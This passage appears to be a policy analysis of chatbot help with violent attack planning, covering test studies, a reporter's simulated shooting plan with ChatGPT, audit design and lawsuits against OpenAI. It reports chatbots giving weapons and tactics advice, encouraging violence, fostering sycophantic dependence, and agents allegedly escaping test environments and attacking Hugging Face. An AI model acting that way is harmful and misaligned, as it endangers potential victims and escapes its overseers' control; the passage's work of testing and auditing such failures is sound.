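OpenAI's complaint about the scoring is fair. An answer could count as assistance if it gave a school's location or a gun shop's address, which are on any online map. Perplexity scored 100 per cent partly because it is a search engine. Other answers were much worse. For example, ChatGPT compared the injuries that different bomb materials cause after the user had expressed hatred of Jews. A single percentage counts both kinds of answer equally. A graded score with separate figures for public facts and expert advice would have been harder to dismiss.

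Imran Ahmed, CCDH's chief executive, argued in the introduction that the requests should have led to "an immediate and total refusal", as quoted in Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. He also called the risk "entirely preventable", citing Claude. Claude's results show that a commercial chatbot can connect a question about knives with what the user wrote earlier, but Claude failed to refuse in almost a third of its answers, so the results don't establish that the risk is entirely preventable. They also don't show how many harmless users Claude would have turned away.

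Ahmed also wrote that a user can go from a vague impulse to an actionable plan within minutes, but the researchers did not test this. They did not give anyone the same tasks with only a search engine, so the study cannot show how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could find without one.

### What 72 answers can establish

A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so its 72 answers are a sample of its behaviour. For a rate near 50 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 72), or about 12 percentage points either way. ChatGPT's true rate of assistance on messages like these could therefore have been between about 50 and 72 per cent.

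Even a company that reported no failures in 72 answers could not rule out a true failure rate near 4 per cent, because a chatbot that gave harmful help at that rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing the whole test. In the earlier illustration with 120 people planning attacks each week, about five of them would get help at that rate.

Both calculations wrongly assume that the answers are independent. Each chatbot's 72 answers come from 18 scenarios with four answers each, and a chatbot that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse all four times. If the four answers always matched, the researchers would in effect have only 18 observations per chatbot. The margin for a rate near 50 per cent would then grow to 23 points, and a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 15 per cent. The real uncertainty lies between the two sets of figures.

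The gap of at least 29 points between Claude and ChatGPT is probably not due to chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and My AI may be only 15 points, which chance could explain.

To learn more about how chatbots respond to attack planning, CCDH would need to test more scenarios, because running the same ones more often would help only a little. *Beyond Simulations*, a study of the therapy app Ash, took 30 prompts from an earlier CCDH test on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and put each one to four models 100 times. That repetition measures very precisely how a model handles those 30 prompts, but reveals little about how it would handle others.

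Test scenarios cannot show what share of real attackers a chatbot helps, however many are run, because the researchers choose what the pretend attackers type. Measuring that share requires looking at real conversations.

### Conversations with real users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Of more than 391,000 messages, 82 expressed users' violent thoughts about others. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of these cases. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often they encouraged or facilitated it, with 17 per cent in one passage and a third in others. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and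 left revenge as an option for afterwards.

These alarming figures come from people whose conversations had already gone badly, and most of the messages whose model is known involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of such logs to find out how newer models would have replied. It gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, scored the model's reply, then discarded that reply and moved on to the user's next message in the original conversation. Every model therefore replied to the same messages, each with the same conversation before it.

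| Model | Replies that facilitated violence | Replies that discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.9% | 20.6% |

The second column covers 28 stretches of conversation from four users, and the third covers 20, also from four users. Some of the users' messages in these stretches were about other things, so a low figure for discouragement does not always mean the chatbot failed.

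OpenAI appears to have made progress since GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that harmful help with violence and self-harm combined fell by 6.2 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but the conversations came from so few people that the fall could have been anything from zero to 15 points. The increase in discouragement was clearer. Grading errors add to the uncertainty, as another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, did the scoring with a method that had matched human judgement about 78 per cent of the time in earlier checks.

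Claude did much better than ChatGPT in *Killer Apps*, but GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 here. The two tests used different models and conversations. CCDH's pretend schoolboy showed several warning signs in four messages, while the real users had spent a long time drawing a chatbot into their beliefs. A company could truthfully advertise whichever result suited it, so an audit needs to include both kinds of conversation.

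In the replays, GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation. They found no clear change in how often it gave harmful help.

### A reporter's two accounts

On 14 April 2026, a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) used a free account and voice mode to simulate planning a mass shooting with ChatGPT. It answered his first questions about guns but stopped cooperating when he hinted that he would not be shooting at a range. About a minute later, he opened a second account and began in much the same way, but ChatGPT gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics and a lot of encouragement, even after he mentioned earlier school shooters and police returning fire. Its safeguards took hold only towards the end of the conversation, which lasted about 20 minutes.

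An anonymous threat-assessment specialist who read the exchange called the results "very disturbing". He said many young attackers are torn about what they mean to do, and that nothing in ChatGPT's replies addressed such doubts. CCDH's separate measure of discouragement is valuable because a refusal alone keeps information from an ambivalent teenager but gives him no reason to talk to anybody.

Two conversations are too few to establish a rate, but they show that ChatGPT's behaviour varied a great deal between similar conversations, and that failures like those *Killer Apps* found still occurred months later. The reporter used voice mode, which may run on a different model from the text chat, so a company that tests only typed messages could miss such failures. OpenAI told the magazine that it had already strengthened its safeguards, but declined to answer questions about the test, including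 whether its systems had flagged the account. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the reporter published long excerpts from the exchange, so readers can judge it for themselves.

No independent test of attack planning appears to have covered the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered at the start of December 2026. No one outside the companies seems to have published a retest of Meta AI, Copilot or Perplexity since CCDH tested them. Meta and Microsoft may well have fixed the faults they said they fixed, but the public has only their word for that, and only OpenAI's word for the limits on weapons information it announced in October.

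### What an audit should contain

Press accounts of the prosecutors' letters do not describe what the audits should test. *Killer Apps* would be a good starting point, because the researchers sent every chatbot the same messages through the apps that the public uses. An audit would need many more scenarios, however. If a chatbot gave no harmful help in 300 unrelated scenarios, its true failure rate on scenarios of that kind would probably be below 1 per cent. Writing realistic scenarios and checking the grades by hand would cost far more than the computing. For their replay test, Moore and colleagues paid only $34 to $228 per run to put a model through every conversation and grade its replies.

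Many of the test conversations should be long. Auditors could copy the design of *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), a study of users with depression, psychosis or abusive partners. Its researchers wrote 25-turn conversations, mostly about everyday tasks such as cooking. They put five signs of risk either all in turn 21 or one each in turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, and compared the replies at turn 21. If a model responds well to the five signs together but badly when they are spread out, it is failing to connect them. For an attack, the signs might be a grudge, a lost job, a gun, a place and a date.

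Sending every chatbot the same fixed messages makes for a fair comparison, but it misses how a real user may go further after getting encouragement. Auditors can test for this with simulated users, which respond to what the chatbot writes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) created 30 of them by combining five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as help with a risky action. Each chatbot then has a different conversation, which makes the results harder to compare, so auditors should use both methods.

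An audit also needs the lawful questions discussed in the previous section, preferably in matched pairs. For example, a simulated user asks when the nearest gun shop opens, once after a conversation about deer hunting and once after a threat against former colleagues. The auditor then compares the two answers. A chatbot that refused both times would do very well in *Killer Apps*, but in this test it would show no ability to recognise danger. Researchers already include harmless users in tests on suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used simulated users at four levels of risk, including no risk.

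Matched pairs can measure needless refusals, but not how often a classifier wrongly sends harmless conversations to reviewers, because those errors need to be far rarer. The loose classifier in the earlier illustration wrongly flagged one harmless user in 1,000. To confirm that a classifier does at least that well, auditors would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless conversations and see no flags. For the strict classifier, which wrongly flagged one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. The company could more easily disclose how many real conversations its classifier flagged in a month and how many of those its reviewers dismissed. Auditors could then read a small random sample, with names removed, to check the reviewers' decisions.

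They should also test how quickly reviewers respond. Auditors could open accounts unknown to the review team, hold conversations that clearly meet the company's own referral criteria, and record when a reviewer opens each one and what the reviewer decides. One senior employee would hold the list of test accounts and stop any report before it reached the police. The company should publish its slowest times as well as the median. If nine conversations waited an hour and the tenth waited four days, which is how long Anthropic took to deal with the threat to its chief executive, the median would still be one hour.

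An earlier CCDH test supports repeating the audit for each new model. On subjects such as suicide and eating disorders, 53 per cent of GPT-5's answers contained harmful content, compared with 43 per cent for the older GPT-4 model, according to the group's slides on the website Better Internet for Kids (2026). OpenAI had reported safety gains for GPT-5. In September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots on conversations about suicide, using the same protocol for models released during the study. Auditors should do the same but keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, because a company could otherwise train its next model to pass.

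Outside testers will also need permission, because anyone who simulates planning a shooting risks losing their account and now risks a visit from the police. Many academics avoid this by testing models through the interface that companies sell to software developers, as in the September study. This makes models easy to compare but leaves out features that companies add in their own apps, such as memory and crisis features. To audit the safeguards the prosecutors want, outsiders would have to test the apps themselves, with a promise that the company will not ban or report them. Companies already support critical research sometimes; OpenAI and Google helped fund the replay study, in which some of their models did poorly.

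### Audits that already exist

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report a company's own safety tests when it releases a model. The cards usually give the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, and Anthropic has also reported how often its models refused harmless ones. System cards are useful and come out sooner than outside research, but the company chooses the questions and grades the answers. The cards also do not report how quickly the company's staff read a flagged conversation.

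The laws already in force have different requirements. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit every year, but the auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, not how a chatbot answers questions about guns. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, a rule that covers suicide but not threats to others. The state's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which excludes almost every mass shooting.

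New York City, where five of the prosecutors who signed the letters work, has since 2023 required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them, so the researchers could not tell which were breaking it. To avoid this problem, a rule on chatbot audits should name the services it covers.

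## How officials can compel the companies to act

State attorneys general can ask a court to order AI companies to make changes that the prosecutors could only request. On 14 October 2026, seven weeks before the prosecutors' letters, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. If the states win or settle, OpenAI may have to make changes that it could refuse in a meeting with Bragg.

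### The eight states' suits

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight attorneys general coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers, and filed complaints with large identical passages. But each filed separately in a court of their own state. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association, that they want to try the cases before local juries.

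The suits rest mainly on state consumer protection laws, which bar businesses from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. To prove deception, a state has to show that OpenAI said something misleading about its product, or left out something important, in a way likely to affect customers' decisions. It doesn't usually have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' cases. Arkansas and some other states add claims such as negligence and defective design.

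Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and the app's age ratings. It also alleges that the company:

- hid features that make users dependent, such as sycophancy and human-like manners
- sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
- gave people unreliable medical, legal and accounting advice
- failed to secure the test environments from which its AI agents escaped, and hid the hacking that followed.

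Help with planning mass shootings is one of many alleged harms. The claim about human oversight may be the most useful to the prosecutors. If OpenAI led customers to believe that people would deal with dangerous conversations, a court could compare that impression with what its reviewers did about accounts like Van Rootselaar's.

The states want civil penalties, deletion of data and orders that could halt some AI testing. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If OpenAI made 50 false statements and the court counted each as one violation, the basic penalty would be $500,000. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 Arkansans who saw them, the penalty would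 be $1 billion, and the risk of that outcome gives a company a strong reason to settle.

Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. In addition, it wants the court to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows they will act in line with human values. Only the request for monitors has much to do with the prosecutors' concerns.

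OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reported that the company also said nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average is weak reassurance, because the few teenagers who confide in ChatGPT for hours barely affect the figure.

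OpenAI has better arguments. The states' allegations may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the states will find it harder to argue that the company hid this fault after that date.

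As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any of the eight suits. OpenAI could try to move them to federal court, but that might only delay them. Dickerson reported that a federal judge sent Florida's similar suit back to state court in September.

The states are following the example of their case against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation over the harm its social networks allegedly did to children. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures and a payment that Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) put at $18 billion. This shows that states can force a large technology company to change its products, but it took almost three years. An AI model would be out of date by then, so an order to test every new model would be more useful than an order to fix a particular one.

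Texas followed on 23 October, suing OpenAI and Altman personally. Its demands are closer to the prosecutors' than those of the eight states. It wants ChatGPT to stop giving tips on committing violence, and it wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, according to Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. California's suit, in November, concerns AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and has little bearing on shootings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, reportedly demanded documents on safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued.

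Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, as are those of Texas and Florida. The prosecutors' coalition takes positions on guns that Democrats usually favour. OpenAI therefore can't dismiss complaints about ChatGPT and violence as one party's campaign. But most of these suits bind only OpenAI, so the other nine companies that received the prosecutors' letters could carry on as before.

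### What earlier letters achieved

Before they sued, attorneys general wrote letters much like the prosecutors'. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to about a dozen AI companies after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. They made few specific requests, but told the companies to protect children and warned that those who knowingly harmed them would answer for it. Within days, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or romance with teenagers. The letter was only part of the reason, since Meta was already facing bad publicity and a senator's inquiry.

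The letter from 42 attorneys general in December 2025 was much more specific. It dealt with sycophantic and delusional answers and asked companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to measures including safety tests before release, independent audits and named executives responsible for the results. No company appears to have publicly accepted the whole list by the deadline. The prosecutors were still asking for audits almost a year later, which suggests that the earlier request had achieved little.

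In June 2026, members of the House Gun Violence Prevention Task Force wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asking them to address chatbots' involvement in gun violence. The members could not subpoena either company because they were Democrats, then the minority in the House. OpenAI announced its limits on weapons information four months later, but no public evidence connects them to the letter.

A group of states subpoenaed OpenAI the same month. A company that ignores a subpoena risks a court order, not just the bad publicity that can come from ignoring a letter. But Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence in the October complaints, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, as limited and already known. If the subpoena had produced damaging internal documents by then, the states seem to have made little use of them.

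A company has good reason to answer a letter from an official who can sue it. In August 2026, fifteen states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI again to demand an explanation of the Hugging Face attack, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced. Two months later Iowa sued OpenAI, and the suit included a separate claim about the company's tests of autonomous agents.

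Officials have had the most success with OpenAI when the company needed something from them. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge OpenAI's plan to restructure its business. Before agreeing not to challenge it, they obtained written commitments from the company, including one to keep a safety committee that can halt a model's release. The prosecutors have nothing comparable to offer OpenAI or withhold from it.

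### What each office can do

A district attorney's strongest powers apply after a crime. Bragg can use a search warrant or a grand jury subpoena to get a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, and can charge anyone who helped commit the crime. Charging the company would raise the same problem of intent as Florida's investigation of OpenAI. In most states, a district attorney has little power to sue a company over an unsafe or misleading product. In California, however, district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue under the state's unfair competition law, which San Francisco's city attorney used in 2024 against websites that make fake nude images of real people.

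The prosecutors could also gather evidence from their own cases. Between them they handle thousands of gun cases a year, and police often search suspects' phones. If each office counted the cases in which a suspect had discussed the crime with a chatbot, and recorded whether the chatbot refused, helped or encouraged him, they would have figures that no researcher or company has published. Those figures would support their letter much better than three well-known cases, and would help an attorney general preparing a suit.

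Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. Once they sue, they can ask a court for penalties and an injunction. A settlement can go further than a judge's order, because a company may agree to measures that no law requires. The prosecutors could ask the states now suing OpenAI to include review times, referral rules and firearm tests in any settlement. That might bring results sooner than waiting for ten companies to act voluntarily.

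The prosecutors' fourth request, for companies to publish their firearm safety policies, would also give attorneys general something to enforce. If OpenAI told customers that trained staff review every serious threat within a day, for example, a state could sue the company if that were untrue. But the company's lawyers will know this and prefer a vaguer promise. Only a legislature can solve that problem, by specifying what the policies must contain, and a law can also cover every company at once.

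### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Any state that sues over a chatbot's answers, or passes a law about them, may have to deal with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, as the victims in the Florida State suits do. Under Section 230, an online service provider can't be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The section doesn't limit federal criminal law, but it overrides inconsistent state law, including criminal law. If it covered chatbots, it could block a charge by Bragg as well as a suit by Arizona.

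Whether Section 230 protects AI companies depends on who provided the information. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, so a service isn't protected for information it helped create. That supports the Florida State plaintiffs' argument that ChatGPT is more than a passive repository. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as House members, have said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that an AI that writes its own poetry or polemics goes beyond what the law protects.

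The argument that Section 230 protects chatbot companies is that a model learned from text other people wrote and responds to what the user types. Courts have protected search engines that extract and rearrange other sites' information. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that the law covered Google when it turned addresses from fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. A chatbot could be seen as rearranging other people's information in the same way, but from a larger body of text.

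This argument works when, for example, Perplexity quotes a gun shop's opening hours from the shop's website, much as a search engine would. It is far less convincing when a chatbot gives a user personal advice that appears on no website, or writes its own lines in a role play the user set up. So Section 230 probably doesn't cover most of the answers in the cases the prosecutors cite, though no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Garcia suit.

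The states' deception claims largely avoid the dispute over Section 230, because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements and safety pages. Even if a court held that Section 230 protected everything ChatGPT produced, Arizona could still argue that OpenAI had lied about how safe the chatbot was.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

New York and California already regulate companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that are due to take effect in January 2027. The table compares the New York and California laws with the prosecutors' requests.

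| Safeguard | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold information that facilitates gun violence | Not required | Not required |
| Lasting crisis protocol | Requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services, but the response need not last | Requires the same kind of referral and a protocol to prevent content about suicide, but the response need not last |
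| Human review and referral to police or a crisis team | Not required | Not required |
| Publish firearm policies | Not required | Requires publication of the suicide protocol only |
| Regular audits | Not required | Requires annual reports from July 2027, but no independent audit |

Neither law requires a company to act when a user threatens other people. If the man from the warehouse never mentioned suicide, a chatbot could give him everything he asked for on Friday without the company breaking either law.

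California's law is stronger than New York's on encouragement. ChatGPT eventually gave Shamblin a crisis number, and a company might argue that this satisfies New York's law. In California, it would also have to explain why its protocol failed to prevent hours of approval before and after the number appeared. Neither law was in force when Shamblin died, and he lived in Texas.

Companies could also dispute which chatbots the laws cover. Character.AI clearly offers companions, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant that doesn't meet New York's definition, which requires several features, including asking personal, emotional questions unprompted. California's definition is broader and probably includes ChatGPT, since it covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service.

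New York and California also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the state's law. The five New York City district attorneys who signed the letters have no role in enforcing it. California lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company there can face lawsuits even if the attorney general doesn't act.

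Earlier versions of both bills came closer to what the prosecutors want. The New York bill originally required a protocol for users who expressed possible physical harm to others, as well as for suicidal users. The California bill originally required regular third-party audits. Legislators removed both provisions before the bills passed. If the New York prosecutors want something more durable than a promise from OpenAI, they could ask the state legislature to restore the provision on harm to others. Because that would extend a duty companies already have, it would probably be easier to pass than a law restricting information about guns, and it would raise fewer First Amendment problems.

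### Lobbying and federal preemption

Technology companies have generally opposed stricter state laws. Common Sense Media and a California paediatricians' group withdrew their support for the state's companion-chatbot bill after late amendments weakened it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill and, on the same day, vetoed a tougher one that industry groups had lobbied against. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging various harms, including violence. Newsom objected that it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, because a company can hardly prove that its chatbot is incapable of encouraging harm.

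The industry is also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national set of rules in place of differing state laws. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports more regulation.

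Companies have a fair complaint about differing state laws. A crisis protocol that must last three days in one state and a week in another would be a nuisance to build and make nobody safer. Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, made a related point in reply to the eight suits, calling for policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". But a national law would help people in danger only if it included a duty to protect them. If it cancelled the states' rules without replacing them, the prosecutors would be left with only their letters.

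Congress has so far resisted blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law that would override many of them, but not those on child safety. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed the law Trump wanted.

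The White House set out its proposals for that law in March 2026. They would leave general consumer protection laws alone, so the eight states' claims of deception would probably survive. But they would stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, such as a shooting by someone who had used ChatGPT to prepare. That would threaten Florida's plan to fine companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, and perhaps any state law that penalised a company for failing to report a user who later attacked someone.

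The administration's position may have softened since. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there would be "no liability shield" for AI's safety risks, according to *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits. But a short remark from one official doesn't withdraw the March proposals. The wording on third parties matters more to the prosecutors than the argument over state and federal power. Congress could set one national standard for crisis protocols and still let states penalise a company whose reviewers find a credible threat and ignore it.
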